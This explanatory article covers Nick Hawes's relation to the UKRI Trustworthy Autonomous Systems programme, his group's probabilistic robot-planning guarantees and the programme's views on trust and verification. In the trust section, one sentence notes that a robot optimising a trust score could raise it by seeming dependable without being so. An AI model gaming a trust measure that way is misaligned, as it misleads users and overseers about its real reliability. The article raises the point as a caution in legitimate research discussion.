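# Nick Hawes and the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme

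## What was the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, and what part did Nick Hawes have in it?

Nick Hawes is a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Oxford, where he directs the Oxford Robotics Institute. He studies how robots can plan when the outcomes of their actions are uncertain. The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme was a British research effort, begun in 2020, to make robots, driverless cars and decision-making software worthy of trust. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, put £33 million into it, according to its announcement when the main research teams started work.

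Hawes appears to have had no part in the programme. He is not named in the list of people who led its research teams, the announced team of the one project his institute hosted, or the schedule of the programme's 2024 showcase. He may have had a smaller role on a grant that those lists do not cover. His recorded connection to the programme is through his institute. Lars Kunze, who led the programme's RAILS project on responsibility for long-running autonomous systems, was at the Oxford Robotics Institute, and Hawes became the institute's director in the year RAILS began.

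### The programme

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts with little or no human control. UKRI defined the term broadly to include software algorithms as well as robots. Sarvapali Ramchurn, the Southampton professor who led the programme's coordinating centre, mentioned a virus-tracing app alongside a self-driving car.

The programme was funded out of concern about how autonomous systems would perform outside controlled settings. UKRI (2021) explained in a later call for proposals that industry already used these systems in specific, controlled conditions, but that using them among large numbers of people, with many more variables, may have unexpected and harmful results. Such harm would also turn the public against the technology. The programme therefore aimed for two properties that are easily confused. A system is trustworthy if it deserves reliance,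 and trusted if people in fact rely on it. People can rely on a system that does not deserve it, or refuse to use one that does. The University of Southampton, in *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, gave the aim as systems "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice", and the TAS Hub was still using nearly the same words four years later.

The idea for the programme came from the Big Ideas initiative of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that funds engineering, computing and the physical sciences, and EPSRC managed the programme. The money came from UKRI's Strategic Priorities Fund. In its 2021 call, UKRI gave the programme's total as £33.7 million, so the usual figure is probably rounded. More than a third of the money, £12 million, went to the Hub, which the University of Southampton ran with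 the University of Nottingham and King's College London. More than 60 outside partners signed up with the Hub, including BAE Systems, the BBC, Boeing, Microsoft Research and Unilever.

Around the Hub stood six nodes, each a research project with a theme of its own. UKRI named their leaders at the launch:

| Node | Leader | University |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Shane Windsor | Bristol |
| Governance and Regulation | Subramanian Ramamoorthy | Edinburgh |
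| Resilience | Radu Calinescu | York |
| Security | Neeraj Suri | Lancaster |
| Trust | Helen Hastie | Heriot-Watt |
| Verifiability | Mohammad Reza Mousavi | Leicester |

Verification means showing that a system, or a model of it, meets a stated requirement. The Verifiability node aimed to automate this for autonomous systems, according to Autonomy and Verification, a research group involved in the node. Governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and duties that determine how people may use a system and who is responsible for it. The Governance node ran from November 2020 to April 2024 and promised regulators general guidance and a detailed modelling framework, according to Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. The Trust node worked on the relationship between people and machines, which Heriot-Watt University's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* calls particularly difficult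 to manage.

UKRI added responsibility to the list later. In February 2021 it offered up to £3 million for as many as four grants of £400,000 to £700,000 each, all to start on 1 January 2022 and last 30 months. It wanted design methods and models that would let people trace responsibility for a system's decisions, failures and overall impact. Applicants had to show how their approach fitted autonomous systems in particular, and general good practice in research was not enough. UKRI also asked for mixed teams of engineers, social scientists, lawyers and philosophers, and suggested that they consider moral, causal and legal responsibility separately.

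Sources differ on how many projects won funding. The Responsible Technology Institute, in *Funding received for long-term autonomous systems project*, counted three, but RAi UK's *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI* describes four responsibility teams meeting in Edinburgh on 10 July 2023 to compare early findings and draw up a joint statement. Four seems right. Three of the projects were represented on an episode of the Hub's podcast, Riley's *AI & Taking Responsibility*, by Kunze for RAILS, the philosopher Shannon Vallor for Edinburgh's Making Systems Answer, and Ibrahim Habli for a York project on assuring responsibility. The fourth was most likely Computational Agent Responsibility, which Autonomy and Verification place within the programme.

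The projects took quite different approaches. The University of Edinburgh's *Project to build trust in autonomous machines* reports that Vallor's team wanted to design systems that are more answerable to the people who rely on them. The University of York's *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS)* describes a planned method for tracing and allocating responsibility across a system's life, from design onwards.

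In March 2024 the programme held a two-day showcase at Savoy Place in London. The schedule in the TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024) gives a fair idea of the range of work it funded. Visitors could see a diagnostic system for robot-assisted triage in emergency departments, a robot that uses causal explanations to help autistic children understand the world, drone and robot swarms, a project on spotting forest pests early, and a jazz quartet with three AI players. There was also a booth on verified autonomy and two on responsibility.

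### Hawes's career

Hawes earned a BSc in 1999 and a PhD in 2004, both in artificial intelligence, at the University of Birmingham. He then held a postdoctoral post in Dublin at the European offshoot of MIT's Media Lab before returning to Birmingham, where he led a group on AI for robots from 2009, according to the University of Oxford's *Nick Hawes* page.

STRANDS, a European Union project that he coordinated from 2013 to 2017, defined the direction of his research. The project was about long-term autonomy, which means mobile service robots that keep working for long periods in everyday surroundings, where doors close, people move about and maps go out of date. He moved to Oxford in September 2017. There he leads the Goal-Oriented Autonomous Long-Lived Systems (GOALS) group, which works on how robots and human-robot teams should choose a sequence of actions under uncertainty. He became director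 of the institute in 2022.

Accounts of his work often mention two deployments. KTH's *Nick Hawes* (2022), a speaker's biography for a summer school in Stockholm, mentions planning software that ran on a four-legged robot at an active nuclear site and on an underwater vehicle that collected data from a network of sensors. Hawes has also been group leader for AI and robotics at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. In an interview with The Robot Report, he called autonomy "closer to being business as usual" in robotics, but within a very limited scope, mostly logistics and increasingly inspection.

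The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology appointed Hawes to its Robotics Advisory Group, according to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Professor Nick Hawes appointed to new government Robotics Advisory Group*. The group advises ministers on robotics policy. It is not part of the TAS programme, though the two are easy to confuse because both concern autonomous systems and operate under public authority.

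### The record of his part

Ramchurn led the Hub, and UKRI named a leader for each of the six nodes. Hawes was not one of these leaders.

The evidence for individual nodes varies, and Security is the best documented. Istanbul Technical University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security* lists Suri and ten co-investigators, and TAS-S's *Advisory Group and Hub Liaison* adds seven advisers and three people who liaised with the Hub. Hawes is in neither list. The Governance node drew on six universities (Edinburgh, Nottingham, Heriot-Watt, Glasgow, King's College London and Sussex), so Oxford was not a member.

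Oxford people did speak at the TAS Governance Node's seminars. The node's *Previous Seminars and events* lists Marina Jirotka on responsible robotics and Carina Prunkl on human autonomy. The talk closest to Hawes's own subject was probably the one on automated decision making for safety-critical applications, given by Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford.

Hawes is not on the management board or the advisory board, each with eleven people, shown in an unofficial copy of the TAS Verifiability Node's home page. The copy is on an unrelated website, so it is only modest evidence. The node would have suited him, since he offers doctoral projects on verification methods for robot behaviour. The only speaker listed under Oxford's name at the 2024 showcase was Carolyn Ten Holter, who was on the transport panel.

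His biographies are consistent with this. The programme does not appear in his two Oxford profiles, his KTH biography or the one that Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 49* (2023) printed in May 2023, when the programme was well under way. This is weak evidence, because short biographies leave out most of a person's grants, but these do mention STRANDS, the nuclear site and the underwater vehicle.

These lists do not rule out a modest role. Hawes could have been a co-investigator in the Functionality, Resilience or Trust node, or had a share in one of the small "pump-priming" projects through which other researchers joined the Hub, without appearing on any of them. Such a role would more likely appear in Gateway to Research (UKRI's public database of grants), on the Hub's own project pages, or in the funding acknowledgements of Hawes's papers. The finding that he had no listed role is based on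 team lists, event schedules and biographies, not on those three sources.

UKRI required every winner of a responsibility grant to put the programme's name in the project title and to credit the programme in all publications from the grant. The acknowledgements in a paper by Hawes should therefore show whether it came from one of these grants.

### RAILS and the Oxford Robotics Institute

RAILS stands for Responsible AI for Long-term Trustworthy Autonomous Systems. It ran from 1 January 2022 to 30 June 2024, the 30 months that the call allowed, according to the University of Oxford's *Responsible AI for Long-term Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. Kunze was then a departmental lecturer at the Oxford Robotics Institute and technical lead of Oxford's Responsible Technology Institute. He has since become a professor at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, UWE Bristol reports.

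The Responsible Technology Institute introduced him alongside four other researchers: Jirotka at Oxford, Jack Stilgoe at University College London, Jo-Ann Pattinson at Leeds and Richard Hawkins at York. The outside collaborators worked mostly on driving or the law, and included the driverless-car firm Oxbotica, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Society for Computers and Law, and a United Nations focus group on AI for assisted driving.

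The team started from the fact that most autonomous systems operate in places that change over time, such as public roads, and that some systems also change because they keep learning after release. Either kind of change can undermine a judgement about safety or responsibility made at release. The project studied this in autonomous vehicles and drones, which are similar enough for some results to apply to both. It grew out of TAS RoAD, an earlier part of the programme that examined responsibility and the data autonomous vehicles record. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Responsible AI for Long-term Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (RAILS)* describes the plan as extending this work from data to processes such as risk assessment and learning.

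Kunze's team promised four things:

- a "map" of responsibility, which would draw on the views of both experts and the public
- a cloud-based model for working out which part of a system caused an outcome and who is accountable for it
- an assurance case, meaning a structured argument from evidence, that a system which keeps learning after release can operate safely
- a governance framework that could adapt as the system and its surroundings changed

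STRANDS was also about long-term operation in a changing world, but neither that overlap nor Hawes's directorship shows that he took part in this project. He ran the institute that employed the project's leader, and he would have had the same connection to any other research there.

Hawes's collaboration with Kunze doesn't establish that he had a part in the programme either, because it began before the programme did. They co-wrote the 2017 overview paper of STRANDS and two 2026 papers on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Both also support Team ORIon, Oxford's student team for household-robot competitions. Colleagues with that history will keep writing papers together whoever funds them, so joint authorship is weak evidence of who held which grant.

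### Who paid for Hawes's research

The best single guide to the money is the curriculum vitae of Bruno Lacerda, a senior researcher in GOALS and Hawes's co-author on much of the group's planning work. Lacerda lists four projects at Oxford, and none of them belongs to the TAS programme:

- RAIN, on robotics and AI for the nuclear industry
- ORCA, on robots that inspect offshore installations
- HUDSON, worth about £400,000, on collecting data from underwater sensor networks
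- *From Sensing to Collaboration*, worth about £6 million, on what Lacerda's entry calls the building blocks of "embodied intelligence"

These projects are listed on Lacerda's CV, so they aren't necessarily grants held by Hawes, the group leader. The Oxford Robotics Institute does name Hawes among the academics on the largest, *From Sensing to Collaboration*, led by Ingmar Posner. The evidence for RAIN is less direct. Lacerda worked on it, and he and Hawes supervised a doctorate on long-term robot inspection in nuclear environments, but this doesn't show how much of the nuclear work RAIN funded.

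Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, also gave money to a wider Oxford programme on human-machine collaboration. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Human-Machine Collaboration (HMC), Year 2* describes what GOALS did with its share. The group worked on planning for robots whose model of the world is too imprecise to fix every action in advance, and on the trade-off between a mission's risk and how much the robot can expect to achieve. It simulated large teams of people and robots in warehouse-style logistics, using a good deal of Amazon's computing, and modelled how human operators behave so that a planner could divide a task between person and machine. The intended uses were disinfecting workplaces with ultraviolet light and fetching data from underwater sensors. AWS was also a collaborator in RAILS, but its gift to Hawes's group was part of the separate human-machine collaboration programme.

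Hawes also had a part in two smaller awards. In March 2019, an EPSRC fund for putting research to use supported his work on the autonomous inspection of solar farms, according to the University of Oxford's *EPSRC Impact Acceleration Account Projects 2017-2021*. The register of NERC, the environmental research council, lists him as a co-investigator on a grant whose leader works at the National Oceanography Centre.

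An acknowledgement of EPSRC or UKRI in one of Hawes's papers does not show that TAS funded the work. EPSRC managed the TAS programme, but it also funded *From Sensing to Collaboration*. Lacerda credits RAIN, ORCA and HUDSON to UKRI, and the TAS programme also has UKRI in its name. Only the programme's name, or a grant number that leads back to it, would show TAS funding.

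## How does Hawes's research let a robot plan under uncertainty with guarantees?

Hawes's group builds a model of a robot's mission that lists the possible outcomes of each action and their probabilities. Software then finds the plan with the highest chance of success and calculates that chance, such as 0.73, before the robot moves. This number is the performance guarantee, and it holds for the real robot only if the model's probabilities are right. Much of the group's later work deals with probabilities that may be wrong.

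### From a map to a policy

The method comes from probabilistic model checking, in which software calculates the probability that a model meets a formal requirement. It starts with a topological map, a graph whose nodes are places and whose edges are direct routes between them. Oxford Robotics Institute's *Mission Planning for Mobile Robots with Probabilistic Guarantees* explains that a map this simple lets the robot keep statistics on whether it got through each edge and how long it took. These statistics supply the model's probabilities.

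*Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019), which Hawes co-wrote, gives an example from an office. When a robot tries to drive between two neighbouring points, it has a 0.7 probability of arriving, a 0.2 probability of ending up somewhere else while avoiding people, and a 0.1 probability of getting stuck and needing help. At lunchtime the probability of getting stuck might rise to 0.4. The planner uses the probabilities for the time of day when the robot will do the task.

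Together these figures define a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a transition function T and a cost function c. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, usually the expected time. A state records the robot's location and anything else that matters, such as whether it has found a certain door open. A policy specifies which action the robot takes in each situation.

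The designer then states the task in linear temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events with operators such as "until" and "eventually". A typical requirement is "Stay out of the stairwell until you have reached the laboratory". The usual alternative is to give the robot a numerical reward for each outcome and have it maximise the total, but Lacerda and colleagues consider translating a goal into rewards cumbersome and error-prone. They use only the "co-safe" part of the logic, which covers tasks a robot can finish in a finite number of steps.

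The robot's best move often depends on what it has already done as well as where it is. The software therefore turns the formula into an automaton whose state records how much of the task is complete. It then pairs each state of the MDP with each state of the automaton to form a larger model, the product MDP. In this model, a robot in the corridor with one room left to visit is in a different state from a robot in the same corridor with two rooms left.

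What remains is to reach a set of goal states G while avoiding a set of forbidden states F. Writing s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states the robot passes through, the highest achievable probability of success from state s is:

Pmax(s) = max over policies π of Pr(some sᵢ is in G, and no sⱼ with j ≤ i is in F), where s₀ = s and the robot follows π

Pmax is 0 in a forbidden state and 1 in any other goal state. Everywhere else it satisfies:

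Pmax(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × Pmax(s′), summed over all next states s′

In words, the chance of success from a state is the average of the chances from the states the best action may lead to. An algorithm called value iteration solves the equation by starting with 1 for goal states and 0 for all others, then updating every state's value until the values barely change. The actions that produced the final values make up the policy.

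Suppose a robot can reach a storeroom by a short route that succeeds with probability 0.90 or a long one that succeeds with probability 0.99. The planner takes the long route and gives 0.99 as its guarantee. It would choose the long route even if it took an hour more, because Lacerda and colleagues rank the probability of success strictly above time. They note that a designer could easily relax this ranking, though they expected this to make little difference in the problems they studied.

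### The 2019 experiments

Earlier methods for finding the quickest policy typically assumed that the robot could complete its task with certainty. In a real building, one locked door can make the whole task impossible. If the planner only maximises the probability of success, no action can then raise that probability above zero, and the robot stops. Lacerda and colleagues added a second objective, progress, which measures how much closer the automaton has moved to completion. Their planner maximises the probability of success first and progress second, and then minimises the expected time. A robot that finds one office locked therefore goes on to check the others.

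They tested this first in a simulated office with six rooms. The robot had to visit three of them without first passing through a point where it might block a fire exit. Each door was open with probability 0.9, and one direct stretch of the route had a 0.2 chance of taking the robot to the forbidden point. The resulting policy took a detour around that stretch and succeeded with probability 0.729, the chance that all three doors are open (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The expected time was 17.27 seconds overall, 18.27 if the robot succeeded and 14.58 if it failed, since a closed door leaves it with less to do.

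The researchers chose these door and route probabilities themselves, so the experiment shows that the calculation works, but not that it predicts what would happen in a real office. The model grows exponentially with the number of rooms, because each door adds another fact to the state, but the planner still handled ten rooms. A rival method, which lets a robot skip parts of a task for a penalty, found the same policy for six rooms but ran out of memory at eight.

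The group also ran the planner on a real robot in a Milton Keynes innovation centre with more than 2,000 square metres of floor space. The robot had to collect an object from one person and deliver it to another, or bring it back if nobody took it, and then move away to avoid standing awkwardly beside them. The map had 94 nodes and four doors that someone had to hold open. The MDP had 10,976 states and the product MDP had 16,672. Building the model, solving it and preparing the policy for the robot took less than seven seconds, fast enough to plan each delivery as the request arrives.

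Robots using this kind of model ran for more than eight months in total during the STRANDS project, at sites including a care home in Vienna. This is good evidence that the planner is practical, but weaker evidence for the guarantees, because the paper does not compare the computed probabilities with how often the robots succeeded.

Guaranteeing an expected time is also weaker than guaranteeing a deadline, since a robot with a good average can still be late. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes addressed this in *Multi-Objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees* by modelling how long each action may take and bounding the probability of finishing in time. In *Difficulty-Aware Time-Bounded Planning Under Uncertainty for Large-Scale Robot Missions*, Staniaszek, Brudermüller and colleagues (2023) considered missions whose tasks have uncertain durations.

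### When the probabilities are themselves uncertain

The storeroom example treated 0.90 and 0.99 as known. In practice, a robot estimates such figures from limited experience, and it may have used the long route only a few times. Suppose the true value is between 0.88 and 0.92 for the short route, and between 0.85 and 0.995 for the long one. The best choice then depends on what the planner is designed to guard against.

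| What the planner compares | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 0.90 | 0.99 | Long |
| Worst case | 0.88 | 0.85 | Short |
| Average, if all values in the range are equally likely | 0.90 | 0.92 | Long |
| Largest possible regret | 0.115 | 0.07 | Long |

An uncertain MDP is an MDP whose probabilities or costs are known only to lie within some set. The most common way to plan with one is to guard against the worst case. In the example, this gives a guarantee of 0.88, which is lower than 0.99 but holds for every value in the range. However, the robot gives up a route that is probably better.

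Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) argue in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* that planning for the worst case is often too cautious. They instead minimise the largest possible regret, which is the gap between the result of the chosen policy and the best result available to someone who knew the true model. The short route's largest regret is 0.115, which occurs if it succeeds with probability 0.88 when the long route would have succeeded with 0.995. The long route's largest regret is only 0.07 (0.92 minus 0.85), so this planner takes it. The paper measures regret in expected cost, but the reasoning is the same.

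The main technical result is an equation that splits a policy's total regret into the amount lost at each step. Value iteration can then minimise the largest regret exactly, provided the uncertainties are independent, meaning that knowing the true figures for one action wouldn't help predict those for another. Often they are dependent. If a crowded day makes both routes worse, for example, the short route's 0.92 never occurs alongside the long route's 0.85, and the long route's largest regret may be only 0.03. A planner that assumes independence still gets a valid upper limit on regret, but the limit may be much too high. For dependent uncertainties, Rigter and colleagues plan in blocks of several steps and keep one version of the model fixed within each block. Longer blocks give a tighter limit but take more computing.

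They tested the method in simulation on three problems: a rescue mission, medical treatment, and an underwater glider crossing part of the Norwegian Sea. The glider needed a single plan that worked at any time between 6am and 6pm, so the researchers built one model from each of 12 hourly forecasts of the real currents. The new method generally had lower regret than the alternatives. One existing optimiser also did well, but it could not solve the medical problem within ten minutes. When the researchers tested the glider plans on currents not used in planning, the methods' results were closer, though the new method still tended to do best with longer blocks.

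These plans are fixed before the mission, but a robot can also learn as it goes. A Bayes-adaptive MDP starts with a probability for each possible model and updates these probabilities after every outcome. If the robot fails twice on the long route, it lowers its estimate of that route's chance of success and may switch to another. A good policy also accounts for how much the robot would learn from trying a route.

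In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes added a way to trade risk against the average result. They optimise the conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. Setting the share to 100% gives the ordinary average, and making it very small approaches the worst case. This protects against both a wrong model and bad luck under a correct one. Even if the long route's true chance of success were 0.99, the robot would still fail on one trip in a hundred. The method did significantly better than the alternatives in their experiments, but it is approximate, so it may not find the best policy.

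Sometimes the robot has no statistics for the places that matter. In *Planning under uncertainty for safe robot exploration using Gaussian process prediction*, Stephens, Budd and colleagues (2024) consider a robot exploring a site where a hazard such as radiation or steep ground varies from place to place. The robot can measure the hazard only where it stands. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts values at new points from nearby measurements, estimates the hazard elsewhere and the uncertainty of each estimate. The planner builds these predictions into an MDP by multiplying the chance of arriving at a place by the chance that the hazard there falls in a given range. It then solves the MDP with the 2019 method.

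Before the robot sets out for a new place, the planner checks the probability that the robot can get there safely and the probability that it can get back to somewhere it has already visited. Both must reach a minimum that the user sets. At each step, the robot rechecks the safety of its current route and picks a new destination if the probability has dropped too low. If no destination passes, exploration ends.

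This guarantee depends on the hazard varying smoothly and on the sensor noise following a known distribution. A small, intense radiation source between two measurements could break the first assumption. The minimum also applies to each trip separately, so risk can build up over a long exploration. In simulations based on real environments, the method explored more than an earlier algorithm while travelling less. Stephens and colleagues also tried it on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, in part of an underground mine in Wiltshire.

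### Guarantees for the robot's movements

The methods above choose between places on a map and leave the movement to other software. Some of the group's newest work plans the movement directly. Oxford Robotics Institute's *Publications @ GOALS* lists two such papers for 2026, both of which appeared earlier as preprints.

*CC-VPSTO* (Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues, 2024) plans a robot's movements under a chance constraint, which limits the probability of breaking a rule. For example, a designer might require that a robot arm have at most a 5% chance of hitting a moving obstacle. The planner describes a movement by a few points that the robot must pass through. It draws many random sets of points, scores the resulting movements, and uses the scores to decide where to draw the next batch. The chance constraint is hard to calculate directly, so the planner uses a substitute that is easier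 to compute. The guarantee therefore depends on how closely the substitute matches the true probability and on the model of what the obstacle may do.

*Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025) uses a logic for requirements on continuous quantities such as distance and speed. Signal temporal logic measures both whether a movement meets a requirement and how comfortably it does so, a score called robustness. If the rule is to stay at least a metre away from people and the robot's closest approach is 1.5 metres, the robustness is half a metre.

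The score works poorly for a robot that keeps replanning as it moves because, for a rule that must always hold, the worst moment determines the score for the whole journey. If the robot has already passed someone at 1.1 metres, nothing it does later can raise the score above 0.1, so keeping a wider distance from the next person doesn't improve it. Ilyes and colleagues define a new score, robustness-to-go, and prove that it depends only on the remaining movement and the remaining part of the requirement. In simulation, a controller using this score performed better than one using the traditional score.

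Moving from a map to continuous movement gives the robot finer control, but the 2025 proof concerns the score itself and does not give a probability of success like the 0.729 for the simulated office. Lacerda and colleagues had already noted that earlier work with such logics could not offer probabilistic guarantees because it lacked an explicit model of uncertainty.

### Thirty-five days at a fusion reactor

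The group's most thoroughly documented industrial trial took place at the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion reactor in Oxfordshire. In *AutoInspect*, Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues (2024) describe leaving a Spot robot in the reactor hall for 35 days in February and March 2024. Twice a day, the robot walked between inspection points, taking pictures and measuring temperature, humidity and gamma radiation. A scheduler sent it back to its charging dock when the battery ran low. It completed 81 missions and walked 15 kilometres.

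People had to intervene 16 times. Ten interventions were minor, such as changing the map, one was serious, and five required a restart of the whole system. The same fault caused all five restarts. It sometimes shut down the robot's software when an operator reconnected to it. The longest stretch without a serious problem was 15 days. The total of six serious interventions and full restarts was an improvement on the 13 in a 49-day trial at a nearby test facility in 2023. One fault in that trial appeared only after the computer had been running long enough to overheat, so a short demonstration would probably have missed it.

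The trial tested endurance but not the planning guarantees. The robot took the shortest path on the map, and if something blocked an edge, the software removed that edge and looked for another path. In 2019 Lacerda and colleagues had criticised systems that simply replan when something unexpected happens, writing that they "lack the performance guarantees required for safe and robust robot deployment". Hawes is an author of both papers. Shortest paths were probably good enough for a fixed round of seven inspection points, but using them means that the strongest evidence of reliability comes from a system without the group's main safeguard.

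At the test facility the robot completed 673 of 730 inspection actions, or 92%, but the planner had not predicted a success rate to compare with this. Checking a high guarantee in the field would also take far more missions. A robot that fails 3% of the time still has about a one in twelve chance of completing 81 missions in a row, so even a month without failures at JET could not have confirmed a success probability like 0.99.

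## How do the programme's ideas of trust, verification and governance compare with Hawes's research?

A planning guarantee is precise, but it covers only a small part of what the TAS programme meant by trustworthy. It gives the probability that a robot will meet a stated requirement, assuming the model is right. The programme's researchers also asked questions that this probability doesn't settle: who should choose the requirement, whether the real machine behaves as the model assumes, whether people will rely on it, and who is responsible when it fails.

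Neither Hawes nor the programme appears to have published this comparison, but their work does overlap. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) acknowledges support from the programme's RAILS project for its research on how drivers affect one another. Hawes therefore co-wrote at least one paper that the programme funded, which gives him a larger part in it than its team lists suggest. The acknowledgement doesn't show that he held a post on the project or that the grant paid for his time.

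### Trust

In September 2021, researchers from all parts of the programme held a workshop on what someone must specify before calling an autonomous system trustworthy. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) sets out ten open problems from the discussion. Three node leaders, Mousavi, Ramamoorthy and Windsor, were among its authors. The paper assumes that every way of demonstrating trustworthiness, from testing to formal proof, needs a specification, a detailed description of what the system must do.

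Hawes's planners need one too, in the form of a logical formula and a quantity to minimise, such as time. Some requirements in the 2022 paper fit this form easily, but others fit only after a person has made a difficult choice. The paper does not discuss his planners, so the table is an inference from how the planners work.

| Requirement | What a planner could use | What people must still settle |
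|---|---|---|
| A warehouse robot never hits a wall | A set of forbidden states | Whether the walls can move |
| A car does not "cut in" after overtaking | A minimum gap | How large the gap should be in each kind of traffic |
| A car gets through a crowded market square | A limit on the chance of a collision, then the shortest expected time | How much risk is acceptable |
| A system treats people fairly | One mathematical definition of fairness | Which definition to use, since some conflict |
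| Users go on trusting the system | Nothing reliable | What would restore their trust, and whether they should trust it |

The wall example comes from software that builds a controller directly from a requirement. People take for granted that walls stay still, but the software allows for walls that move into the robot, so it reports that no safe controller exists. Hawes's planners avoid this problem because their model lists what each action can lead to, and nobody would list a moving wall. The assumption remains, but it is in the model, so someone who reads only the requirement will miss it.

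Abeywickrama and colleagues use the market square to show that safety can conflict with other goals. A car is safest if it waits until the way ahead is completely clear, but it makes better progress if it creeps forward. The 2019 planner from Hawes's group ranks success strictly above time, so it would tend to wait. A planner with a fixed limit on the chance of a collision could creep forward, but someone would have to choose that limit.

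Trust can also fall when nothing is wrong with the robot. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that designers may then have to change how a system behaves even though it is perfectly safe. Suppose care-home staff dislike a robot passing close behind them and start switching it off, even though its chance of finishing a round without touching anyone is still 0.99. The designers could require a wider gap, and the planner could calculate how much longer a round would take, but its calculations would not show that the staff wanted the gap.

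Adding a trust score to the model and having the robot keep it high would be a mistake, because a robot can raise such a score by seeming dependable without being so. Trust would also be hard to measure. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Responsible Ai UK, a research network that Ramchurn now leads, notes that practitioners usually measure stand-ins for trust, such as user engagement and complaints. It draws lessons from the TAS programme and others like it, including France's Confiance.ai. One lesson is that more trust is not always better, and that users need to know when to rely on a system and when to doubt it.

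A success probability could help with this, since staff who know the figure is 0.99 can expect about one failure in a hundred missions. The plan behind the figure is much harder to understand. Even the model for the Milton Keynes delivery robot had far too many states for a user to read through. In DAISY, the programme's hospital triage project, the system instead applies rules that clinicians wrote, so that doctors can examine its reasoning and make the final decision themselves (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, 2026). It has not yet had a trial with real patients, so we don't know whether this earns doctors' trust.

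### Verification

Writing for the Verifiability node, Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* that people want to know both whether a system works reliably and whether it works for their benefit, a quality they call "beneficiality". Their example of a reliable but harmful system is the robot in the 1984 film *The Terminator*. A more ordinary example is a machine that secretly pollutes more than the law allows.

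Hawes's guarantees measure reliability. His approach also helps a little with beneficiality, because the designer writes the goal as a formula that anyone who knows the logic can read. But the calculation cannot show whether the goal is good for the people around the robot.

Mousavi and colleagues do not believe that one language or tool can verify a whole autonomous system. One of their case studies is a firefighting drone, which has to fly, find the fire and decide what to do. Different parts of such a system may need different methods, including mathematical proof, simulation, physical tests and monitoring the system as it runs. The node set out to connect these methods so that results about the parts would support a conclusion about the whole. By the time of the paper, the node's researchers had designed languages for describing a robot's required properties and surroundings, and written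 an algorithm to detect anomalies during operation.

Their long-term aim was a "verified autonomy store", something like an app store for robot software. Each component would come with its models, a list of its properties and the evidence for them. The store would check each component on submission and after every update, and add test results from real use. One of Hawes's planners could be a component in such a store, with the guarantee as part of its evidence.

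#### Checking a design and computing a policy

Much verification starts from a design that already exists. An engineer writes a controller, a tool checks it against the requirement, and the engineer fixes whatever fails. Hawes's method starts from the requirement and computes the policy. The mathematics is nearly the same. For a fixed policy π, the probability of success from any state s that is neither a goal nor forbidden satisfies:

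Pπ(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) × Pπ(s′), summed over all next states s′

The planner's equation is the same as this one, except that it uses the best action in each state instead of the action that π prescribes. Suppose the robot in the storeroom example must succeed with probability at least 0.95. A check of the short route gives 0.90, so the design fails and the engineer has to think of another. The planner finds the long route, which succeeds with probability 0.99. If the requirement were 0.995, the planner would also show that no policy in the model could meet it, which a check of one design cannot do.

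Another advantage of checking is that engineers can apply it to software that no planner produced. The fault behind the inspection robot's full restarts at JET arose when an operator reconnected. A mission model would probably leave out reconnection because it is not a movement between places on a map, so tests or a monitor would have a better chance of catching the fault. Farrell and colleagues list the automatic construction of correct controllers as one technique among several, alongside model checking, testing and monitoring.

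#### The gap between the model and the robot

The usual objection to a planning guarantee is that it describes a model, and a real robot can fail in ways the model leaves out. Hawes's group partly addresses this by planning for a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate.

This works when only the numbers are wrong, but a trustworthy range takes a lot of data. Completing a route 20 times out of 20 rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below about 0.86. Ruling out rates below 0.99 would take about 300 trips without a failure. Both figures hold only if conditions stay the same, so a robot that has only worked in summer may have learned little about winter.

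The answer is much weaker when the model leaves something out. A range of probabilities covers only the outcomes that the designer listed. An ordinary MDP also assumes that the robot knows which state it is in, and robots often misread their surroundings. Farrell and colleagues describe a system that sees a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus and concludes that a pedestrian is crossing the road. They add that some errors matter far more than others, since mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign is fairly harmless but mistaking it for a 30 mph sign is not. Some models allow for unreliable perception, but they are much harder to solve and still need a realistic account of how the sensors fail.

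So planning that accounts for model error narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Farrell and colleagues still call the gap "a major obstacle" in their report on a June 2024 workshop, whose participants included four people who co-wrote the Verifiability node's paper. In one of their case studies, on a robot arm for removing space debris, requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

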